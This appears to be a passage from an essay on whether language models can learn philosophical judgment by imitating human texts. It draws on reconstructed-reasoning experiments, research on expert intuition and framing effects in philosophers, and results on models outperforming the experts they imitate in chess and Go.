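| The same thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

The reconstructed thoughts improved results more than nearly 17 times as much real text did. In the last row, the thoughts had nothing to do with the passages around them, yet about 85% of the improvement over repeated text remained on MATH, so most of it seems to have come from seeing worked reasoning. On GSM8K, only about half remained. Seeing the thinking behind a particular passage therefore helped too, though how much depended on the test.

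GPT-4o-mini was also a much stronger model than the one in training, and might simply have passed on its own mathematical ability. A second experiment addresses this. After a short start on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, the small model had to write its own. For each passage it sampled four candidate thoughts, Z, and chose among them with probabilities proportional to the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

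where X is the passage. The numerator is high if the thought is plausible in itself and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator corrects for how readily the model produces that thought on reading the passage. The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write better ones, and repeated the cycle. Scores on MATH rose through three rounds, and the resulting models beat others that had received the same amount of training on the raw text. Nobody told the models which thoughts were correct. The only signal was how well a thought accounted for what the author had written.

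This counts against a strong reading of Dai's objection, since models can evidently infer reasoning missing from a text well enough for it to be useful. However, the experiments are small, and mathematics is a favourable case because only a few routes lead from one line of a derivation to the next, and a mistaken thought makes the next line harder to predict. Ruan and colleagues found cases where later rounds corrected earlier mistakes. They could also measure progress on problems with known answers.

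Philosophical prose constrains the missing thoughts much less. For example, in one paragraph Lewis explains why two-boxers are not rich. The thought "This author is a committed two-boxer and now has to answer the obvious objection" is true and would make the paragraph much easier to predict, but it contains no assessment of whether the answer succeeds. A method that rewards predictive thoughts could fill a philosophical corpus with notes about authors' allegiances. We don't know whether this would happen, because the experiment used mostly mathematical text.

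The nearest thing to a test on philosophy is an experiment with writing that has no correct answer. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, collected stories, essays and other pieces, using readers' upvotes as a first indication of quality for some of them. For each piece y, written in response to a request x, they searched for the plan z that would make the piece least surprising to a language model:

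z* = arg min<sub>z</sub> PPL(y | x, z)

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. A model drafted a plan, then rewrote it one segment at a time, keeping whichever version lowered the perplexity most. Under the formula alone, a plan that included the finished piece would score best, so the instructions had to discourage copying. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these plans, plus about 17,000 examples of reasoning from fields such as mathematics and programming. On writing tests, this model beat strong open models and was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were leading systems about a year earlier.

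So training on reconstructed plans can improve writing even where nobody can check the answer. It is less clear that the plans resemble what the writers thought. They contain hesitations such as "Hmm" and "Wait, that's a bit", but the instructions asked for these. *COIG-Writer* (2025) instead had people work backwards from Chinese creative writing to the reasoning that might have produced it. They checked that each step followed from the previous ones and that nothing contradicted the text, but a fictitious thought process could pass both checks. This may not matter if the aim is only to write well. It matters more for philosophical judgment, because an author who weighed the objections fairly can produce the same paper as one who rationalised a conclusion fixed in advance. Training a model on a reconstruction that fits both authors would teach it to write such papers, but not which author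 to resemble.

Ruan and colleagues also note that thoughts about a few sentences at a time may miss the planning behind a research paper or a novel. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs the planning, order of edits and tool use behind a whole software project. Doing the same for philosophy would mean covering years in which an author read, argued and abandoned drafts, and most of this probably left no written evidence.

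### Checking a copy against human reasoning

If nobody can observe philosophical reasoning directly, it may be enough to test models that imitate it. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building a series of progressively better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with human reasoning that the developers had held back from training. The models would also check one another's answers, which could differ as long as each model judged the others' acceptable and not disastrous. If this agreement persisted as the models improved, people could start to trust them.

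Dai replied that people could easily miss an error because they did not know to test for it. The models may fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet. Agreement between models would do little to rule this out, because models that learned from the same texts may well share the same gaps.

The proposal is more useful as a test of specific abilities. A random sample of withheld papers would mainly show how well a model predicts more of the same literature. A stricter test would be to withhold everything written after 1962, ask the model to examine the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, and see whether it produces anything like Gettier's cases. Success would be some evidence that older texts record enough of the skill of proposing arguments for a model to learn it. But this evidence would concern a kind of problem that people have since learned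 to recognise, so it would not answer Dai's point.

### The comparison with hands

In January 2024, Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* approached the same worry by comparing philosophical reasoning to drawing hands, which image generators were then notoriously bad at. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, could draw convincing faces and landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs on one hand. Dai collected the usual explanations for these errors and asked which of them also applied to philosophy.

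| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Is good training material scarce? | Yes, hands are often small and blurred in photographs | Yes |
| Is much of the available material unhelpful? | Yes | Yes, including a lot that carries the label "philosophy" |
| Is it a small share of all training data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people quickly produce more good examples? | Yes, by taking photographs | No |
| Do people understand the principles? | Yes, hand anatomy holds no deep mysteries | No |
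| Can people easily recognise mistakes? | Yes | No |

Two other explanations were specific to hands. Hands take many poses and grip many kinds of object, and a flat image shows only part of a hand because the rest is hidden. This partial view resembles the problem of hidden state, since a paper also shows only part of the reasoning that led to it, although a photographer can capture the rest of a hand from another angle.

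Dai concluded that philosophy has many of the features that made hands hard for image generators to draw, but none of those that made the problem fixable. The prediction about hands has largely come true, and progress had begun before Dai made it. Ten months before Dai's post about Stable Diffusion, Velie (2023) reported in *AI Image Generators Finally Figured Out Hands* that a new version of Midjourney, a rival generator, could usually draw five fingers. *HandEval* (2025) still describes extra and missing fingers as frequent, even in advanced generators. By 2026, the reviewer in Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* had looked for mangled hands in images from the latest Meta, Google and OpenAI tools and found the images mostly competent. However, *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026) concludes that leading generators still struggle to produce flawless images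 of people and hands in complex scenes.

*Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) describes a direct way to reduce anatomical errors in generated images. The researchers made deliberately defective images, with faults such as extra or missing fingers, and used them to train a generator to prefer sound anatomy. An automated judge then marked new images pass or fail, and the failure rate dropped substantially. People could do something similar for part of philosophy, since they can easily insert an invalid step into a valid argument and train a model to find it. Spoiling a correct ethical theory is much harder because philosophers don't agree on which theory is correct.

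Image generators' progress at drawing hands supports Dai's account of what makes a problem fixable, but it does not show that models will stay bad at philosophy. If the leading companies relied on targeted feedback about anatomy, then philosophy lacks the remedy that worked. If the progress came mostly from larger models and datasets, philosophical reasoning might improve in the same way, without anyone needing to recognise good philosophy reliably. Dai's more practical concern is that many people might mistake apparent improvement in philosophy for real improvement and rely on a model whose faults are harder to notice than a six-fingered hand.

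### Reasons to expect the skill anyway

Carlsmith argues that developers need AI to have both the capability to do what he calls human-like philosophy, the sort that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition to reason that way when the occasion arises. He thinks suitably advanced AI will probably have the capability by default, because a system that is better than humans in every area is also better at this. For example, a superintelligent system would be able to work out how people would extend their ethics to a hard question about what counts as manipulating someone. The main difficulty would be getting it to act on the answer.

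An AI better than humans at everything would by definition be better at philosophy, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can build one from the existing written record. Carlsmith's practical advice suggests some doubt about that record. He wants developers to prefer top-quality examples of people extending a concept or principle to a new case as they meet it over the theoretical arguments that fill most academic papers. He also allows that philosophical capability may arrive later than people need it, and that getting it sooner could take specialised data and effort.

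Carlsmith doubts that every philosophical question has an objectively correct answer, particularly in ethics, and asks only that AI systems reason in ways people would endorse. This standard makes human texts more relevant, since they are evidence of what people endorse, but it removes one reason for optimism. If there is a single correct way to reason about a subject, an AI may learn it from other subjects where it also works, whereas it could learn a way of reasoning peculiar to humans only from humans.

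Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about truth, and gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The essay argues that AI can mimic whatever gives people philosophical knowledge, which could mean copying the ability or copying what people with the ability write. Dai would presumably accept that AI could copy the ability, but doubt that copying the writing leads to it. Bentham's Bulldog also offers an analogy with evolution that avoids this issue. Natural selection favoured a general ability to reason, and philosophical ability came with it, even though being right about Newcomb's problem didn't help anyone's ancestors have more children. Training an AI to be generally intelligent might also produce philosophical ability as a side effect, whatever philosophy its training text contains.

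The analogy assumes that evolution gave humans reliable philosophical judgment, which is disputed. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reasoning from the wrong intuitions might make a system's beliefs consistent without making them true.

The same concession affects two plans in the essay. One is a ladder, in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these grade the next generation, and so on. At each step, judges must recognise work better than their own. Evaluation therefore has to make up for whatever the texts lack, and its errors can accumulate over repeated rounds of selection. The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different approaches to forming beliefs, such as how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity, and see which does best on questions with checkable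 answers. They would then put philosophical questions to the winner. But two systems could be equally good at physics and forecasting even if one started from the intuition that only experiences matter and the other from the intuition that promises matter too. Shulman's test would rank them equally, although they could disagree about what to do.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents a more general case for optimism. Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic, holds that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics. In his view, it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and its methods are not starkly different from theirs. He also thinks it advances through the incremental work of thousands of researchers rather than through isolated visionary leaps. The post infers from this view that if people can build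 AI that automates the natural and formal sciences, they can also build AI that automates philosophy. A system that can use the methods of science could use most of the methods of philosophy, and many copies could work on small problems in parallel.

If the claim about incremental progress is right, Dai's shortage of data is less severe, because thousands of ordinary papers each contain a small new distinction or objection for a model to learn from. Ruthenis's view that a few people make the decisive discoveries implies that the corpus contains very few examples of important new ideas. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers contribute something new.

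The inference from shared methods is weaker. Even if philosophers and scientists reason alike, AI might become good at science because experiments and proofs correct its mistakes during training. That ability could carry over to philosophy, but shared methods do not guarantee this, since philosophers would use them without the correction. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, though without much confidence.

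In a reply in the comments, Dai asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics. Solomonoff induction, a rule for predicting observations that favours hypotheses with short computer programs, does the same for science. Both accounts are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing comparable. This is a good question for Williamson, but it doesn't show that imitation will fail. Language models learned to write clear and even stylish prose although nobody has a formal theory of good prose. They had a great deal of it to copy, and readers who could tell when it was bad. The lack of a theory is a bigger obstacle to verifying philosophical skill than to acquiring it.

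### Choosing whom to imitate

Even a perfect record of philosophical reasoning would contain many mistakes. Replying to Carlsmith, Dai points out that philosophers disagree so much that many of their conclusions and methods must be wrong. The survey figures support the claim about conclusions. If there is an answer to whether time travel is metaphysically possible, at least 41.0% of respondents have it wrong. The claim about methods needs further argument, because people can reason equally well from different starting points. But if both sides used the same methods on time travel, those methods led about half of the people who used them to the wrong answer.

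Dai thinks this leaves AI developers with two unattractive options. They can impose one philosophical tradition on everybody else, or have AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, perhaps with some compromise between them. Pretraining on a broad corpus tends toward the second, but developers move toward the first when they select texts or reward particular answers.

A model could use a latent skill to judge between philosophical traditions if the skill were independent of them. Spotting invalid steps seems to be such a skill, but it is less obvious that one exists for judging whole approaches to philosophy. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* imagines a model that writes exquisitely in the manner of Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher whose work many analytic philosophers find obscure. An analytic philosopher would call the result bad philosophy, and a phenomenologist,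 whose tradition starts from the description of experience, would object just as strongly to the analytic alternative. Neither could persuade the other by argument, because they disagree about what counts as a successful argument.

The commenter asks whether it is risky to ignore this when filtering texts to produce a good AI philosopher. Another reader wonders about fine-tuning on Derek Parfit, David Lewis and Shelly Kagan's lectures about death. All three are analytic philosophers, so the suggestion shows how easily choosing texts for quality can turn into choosing a tradition. Dai plans to work out, probably by analytic methods, what people in both traditions are really doing, and then decide how to proceed. If that takes too long, Dai guesses that developers will filter the training data according to their own taste in philosophy and everyone else will have to hope the results are good.

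## How human experts acquire judgment with and without feedback

A model can't inherit philosophical judgment from philosophers who lack it. Philosophers train for years, but long training doesn't guarantee good judgment. Psychiatrists also train for years, and studies have often found their judgment poor even after long experience. Psychologists have studied why practice makes people good at some kinds of work but only more confident at others, and much of the explanation involves feedback.

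### Where experience produces sound intuition

Decision researchers and cognitive researchers once held very different views of experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that they disagreed because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied experts on static things, such as physicists. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount that Shanteau's review sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed.

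| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Chess masters, mathematicians, physicists, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes. People must also have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

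Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers traced the ability to specific cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Chess masters learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play.

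Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Clinical judgment often does badly too. A review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, compared professionals with statistical formulas or similar mechanical methods. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

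The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments kind if they give accurate, reliable feedback and wicked if feedback is absent or biased, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Weather forecasting is a kind environment, while Hogarth's best example of a wicked one involves an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which hospital patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Philosophy could be wicked in a similar way, because a professor who teaches that some verdict is obvious, and helps to hire people who find it obvious, will later find that most colleagues agree.

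Confidence is a poor guide to skill. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value, but he still felt certain. Reputation is also a doubtful guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, and observe that some research relies on credentials or peer nominations instead. Anyone choosing good philosophers for a model to imitate would have to rely mostly on credentials and nominations like these.

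### Philosophy task by task

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Philosophers, too, are probably skilled at only some of their tasks.

Finding an invalid step comes close to meeting both conditions. The form of an argument shows whether the conclusion follows, and somebody can correct a student's mistake within minutes by producing an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. Students also get fairly quick correction when they build counterexamples. If a student offers a new case against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, a classmate can point out that the belief in it isn't justified. It is harder to check whether the person in the case lacks knowledge, because that depends on people's verdicts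 about the case.

Some evidence suggests that philosophers are unusually good at such tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, cite a study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence substantially better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. They also cite a study in which philosophers did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

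These results don't show that philosophical training produced the skill, because people who already reason carefully may be more likely to choose philosophy. A 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

Philosophers can check their verdicts on imaginary cases only against other people's verdicts, and they may not get much practice at making them. *Intuition practice* argues that if philosophical training made intuitions more reliable, practising them should improve them further, yet philosophers are reluctant to practise. Even if they did, they would need known correct answers to check their verdicts against.

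Philosophers get the least correction when they weigh one whole theory against another. Cues such as simplicity or explanatory power might still be valid, but nobody can check whether they correlate with truth in philosophy without knowing which theories are true.

### Order and wording in philosophers' verdicts

Nobody can grade philosophers' verdicts, but researchers can test whether they depend on things that shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of two trolley cases in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. In Switch, a bystander saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one. In Push, the bystander saves them by pushing a heavy person into its path. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group who rated the two acts as equally good or bad.

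| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Opinions of Push are fairly stable, but opinions of Switch fall to match them when Push comes first. Assuming the two groups of philosophers were otherwise alike, the 19-point gap means that at least 19% of them would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

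The order of the scenarios also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. He interprets this to mean that philosophers use their skill in such cases more to choose principles that rationalise a verdict afterwards than to apply principles consistently. If so, a model that imitates philosophers could learn to do the same. But the larger 2015 study did not reproduce the effect, finding 59% and 62%.

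That study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. The researchers asked half of them to reflect on each case, consider other ways of describing it, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the others, and reflection did not reduce them.

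The study also tested whether wording affected people's choices. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so Program A leaves 600 people dead. Some participants saw a similar scenario about a nuclear accident first. In the first scenario of this kind that they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when the options mentioned lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. So the wording determined the choice for at least 47% of the philosophers. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better.

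Participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The two wordings would then describe different options, and it could be rational to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts on framing presumably know that the numbers are exact.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly better results for philosophers when they tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. By a strict statistical criterion, only the lives-or-deaths wording biased the philosophers. Laypeople were also less willing to divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman when the question mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' rescue. Across all five scenarios, though, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann think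 philosophers may have an advantage on particular effects, but nobody can predict which ones without experiments.

These studies measure verdicts on short, mostly moral cases, so they don't show that philosophers lack skill in argument. The philosopher Regina Rini has also questioned whether the studies identify the right people as experts. If asked whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but ignore global poverty, Peter Singer would remember the answer he has defended for forty years and would not need a fresh intuition. The philosophers who were swayed may therefore be those without settled views, who may never rely on such intuitions in print. The 2015 study found order effects just as large among philosophers who said their opinions were stable, but Rini replied that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable. Schwitzgebel (2015) accepts that the two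 studies are "hardly decisive".

### A defence of philosophers' expertise

The philosopher Steve Clarke has drawn a stronger conclusion from the research on other professions. In every field examined where professionals have accurate intuitions, they get clear, reliable and timely feedback. Philosophers don't, so Clarke argues that their intuitions are very unlikely to be accurate.

Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, replies that the research covers the wrong tasks, mostly predicting events, intervening in them, or sorting things into existing categories. A nurse who predicts a heart attack needs to see whether it happens. A philosopher who analyses knowledge is trying to explain what people have when they know something, and predicts no event. Bach suggests that useful feedback for this work concerns how coherent, simple and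 unifying a theory is.

Bach also thinks comparing experts with formulas is misleading. A formula with three variables (previous convictions, type of offence and breaches of prison rules) predicted which released prisoners would reoffend more accurately than Pennsylvania's parole procedure did. But somebody first had to work out which variables to use, and philosophers' work may be closer to that than to applying the formula. Professionals who do worse than a formula can also still do better than novices, as one study found for stock pickers.

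The reply weakens Clarke's inference but doesn't show that philosophers are good at judging theories. They can check a theory for coherence and probably get better at it with practice. Two coherent theories can still contradict each other, and philosophers disagree about how much simplicity should count.

Bach argues more convincingly that philosophers could be both biased and expert. Chess masters often abandon the correct solution to a problem if an unrelated one has misled them, yet nobody doubts that they understand chess better than novices. In chess, however, the results of games independently establish this expertise.

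### Learning from skilled but biased authors

If philosophers are skilled at finding flaws in arguments but biased in their verdicts on cases, training a model to predict their judgments rewards it for learning both the skill and the bias. Suppose a model had to predict whether the philosophers in the 2012 study rated Push and Switch as equal, with half of them seeing each case first. A model that ignored the order could do no better than assign a probability of 63.5% to "equal" every time, for an average loss of 0.656. Learning the order effect would lower the loss to 0.637, an improvement of about 0.02. A model would gain roughly as much by detecting valid arguments if critics judged them correctly only 60% of the time. Learning the effect of wording on the choice between disease programs would lower the loss by 0.117.

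Philosophers writing papers have time to reconsider their judgments, unlike those answering surveys. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion. If order effects do influence published conclusions, they matter less when authors have encountered the cases in different orders, because their errors then don't all go in the same direction.

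An imitator can be more accurate than its teachers when their errors are random. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, not to the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because each formula consistently applied habits of judgment that the clinician sometimes departed from. But a formula would also copy a clinician's consistent errors, such as always giving one test scale too much weight.

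The trolley literature may contain an error of this second kind. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back toward the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person on the track. Moral philosophers widely think diverting it is permissible. In a 2008 article, Mike Otsuka suggested that they might think so because Thomson introduced the case alongside the ordinary Switch case. When Otsuka showed students a case like Push first, and then a looping version of it, most of those who voted said diverting the trolley was wrong. This was only a show of hands in a lecture, but if Otsuka is right, nearly everyone who reads the literature meets the cases in the same accidental order, and a model that averaged over all the literature's authors would still inherit the effect.

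## Imitation in chess, mathematics and forecasting, where results can be checked

Goldberg's formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they copied. A language model can similarly outperform the experts it imitates. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence when the model outperforms every one of them. They tested for it in chess, where game results measure a player's strength regardless of anyone's opinion of the moves.

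### A chess program stronger than the players it copied

The researchers started with about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned to predict the written record of a game, one character at a time. The models received the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the rules of chess or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, set to three levels of strength. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

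| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | Not above 1500 |

A gap of 450 points is large. Under the usual rating formula, the stronger player can expect to score about 93%.

The improvement appeared only at low temperature. At temperature 1, a model plays each move about as often as people do, including mistakes. At 0.001, it nearly always plays the move it considers most probable. For the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than five. A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then give away a queen, but if other weak players make their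 mistakes in different positions, the most probable move there is a sound one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model with the 1500 cap didn't outplay the players it learned from because their games were not varied enough. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variation with each higher cap. On their account, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes recovers play at about 1500. The same isn't true of 1500-rated players compared with 2000-rated ones, presumably because players rated 1500 misunderstand many of the same things. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three sets of games, and the measure leaves out most middlegame positions because they rarely recur.

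### Why low temperature can help

The theory behind the experiment is short. Suppose k experts face the same questions equally often, and expert i answers according to a probability distribution f<sub>i</sub>. The best imitator learns their average:

f̄ = (f<sub>1</sub> + … + f<sub>k</sub>) / k

At temperature 1, the imitator's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, so the imitator can't beat the best expert. At a low enough temperature it can, but only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best expert.

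Three chess players who face the same position illustrate both possibilities. The table gives the chance of playing the best move.

| | Each player | Imitator at temperature 1 | Imitator at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player has a different favourite blunder | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| All three share a favourite blunder | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an imitator can outperform a single expert who errs at random, and every member of a group of experts who each know one kind of position and guess at the rest. They caution that these gains come only from removing errors, and are no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

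### Independent judges and unanimous schools

Lowering the temperature is like holding a vote among the experts. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of such votes in 1785. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

Σ<sub>k=51</sub><sup>101</sup> C(101, k) × 0.6<sup>k</sup> × 0.4<sup>101−k</sup> ≈ 98%

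Now suppose the judges belong to three schools of about equal size, and everyone in a school gives the same answer. Each school is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Any two schools can outvote the third, so the majority is right if at least two schools are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

The 101 judges are now barely more reliable than one. If each judge is right less than half the time, a majority vote is right less often than a single judge, and even less often when the judges' errors are independent.

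| Who votes | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 40% |
| Three unanimous schools | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| Eleven unanimous schools | 75% | 25% |
| 101 independent judges | 98% | 2% |

Philosophy seems closer to the unanimous schools than to the 101 independent judges, at least on questions where a single argument persuades most of one side. Most two-boxers in Newcomb's problem rely on the dominance argument. If it is unsound, they have all made the same mistake. A thousand of them therefore provide little more evidence than ten.

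Philosophers who disagree about everything else can still make the same mistake about Newcomb's problem, for instance because they learned it from the same textbook. This weakens the objection that the profession is not made up of a few blocs, which the PhilPapers Survey suggests by finding only weak correlations between philosophers' answers to different questions. A better objection is that philosophers examine an argument before they accept it. If they do this independently, each acceptance adds some evidence that the argument is sound.

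The survey's close splits would be unlikely if philosophers judged independently and were each right 60% of the time. On whether time travel is metaphysically possible, 42.3% said yes and 41.0% said no. Fewer than one in a thousand polls of 300 such judges would split that evenly. So unless the question has no right answer, philosophers are either hardly better than chance on it or share many of their errors. A 60/40 split would be less informative, because it could come from independent judges who are right 60% of the time, in which case the majority is almost certainly right, or from 60% of philosophers belonging to the same mistaken school.

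It is also unclear whether philosophers are right more than half the time. Dai may be right to doubt their conclusions on some questions, and Bentham's Bulldog may be right to be more confident on others. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which questions a majority vote would help answer.

With more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if most voters are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, because the true answer came up more often than any particular false one. Philosophers' errors are probably less varied. Most debates have only a few serious positions,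 and each wrong one has able defenders who persuade others.

### Other ways to outperform the experts

Abreu and colleagues call this removal of scattered errors skill denoising. They also describe two other routes to transcendence, skill selection and skill generalisation.

Selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Suppose lawyers answer 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of questions about cryptography, and for cryptographers it is the other way round. On a test with equal numbers of both, each group scores 70%. If each group writes 80% of the text on its own subject, a model that imitates this text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, without any lowering of the temperature. For two experts, a and b, transcendence of this kind requires that

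E[(r<sub>a</sub> − r<sub>b</sub>)(g<sub>a</sub> − g<sub>b</sub>)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over test questions. So better experts on a topic must tend to write more about it. In the paper's experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each simulated expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

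Philosophers specialise too, and decision theorists presumably write much of the technical literature on Newcomb's problem. Most of them favour taking both boxes, so a model trained on that literature may lean the same way. Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on r, which we can't measure because nobody can observe who is right about the problem. Specialists may also have chosen their field because of what they already believed, as a religious person might choose the philosophy of religion.

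In generalisation, a model combines knowledge from different experts to answer questions that no single expert could. One expert might know who invented a device, while another knows where that person was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on separate facts like these and on 80,000 combinations that a single expert could have made. They then tested it on new combinations, with questions like where the device's inventor was born. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that used statistical shortcuts. When the model could write down the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly.

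This comes closest to the latent skill hypothesis. A model that learned Gettier's method from epistemologists and a definition of promising from ethicists might construct a counterexample to the definition. But the simulated experts already knew every fact that the model combined, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover discovering new skills.

### Learning from results in Go

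In Go, training on wins and losses improved on imitation alone. To build its program AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network on strong players' games until it correctly predicted 57% of their moves. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it according to who won. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The developers also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but played Go worse.

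In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that human data has made AI systems very general, but they expect superhuman ability to come mainly from systems that learn from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They write that what AI can learn from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" in several important fields, including programming and mathematics (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

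They also argue that imitators inherit the mistaken assumptions of their time. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. Rewarding a system for pleasing human judges doesn't solve this, because the system can't discover strategies that the judges underrate.

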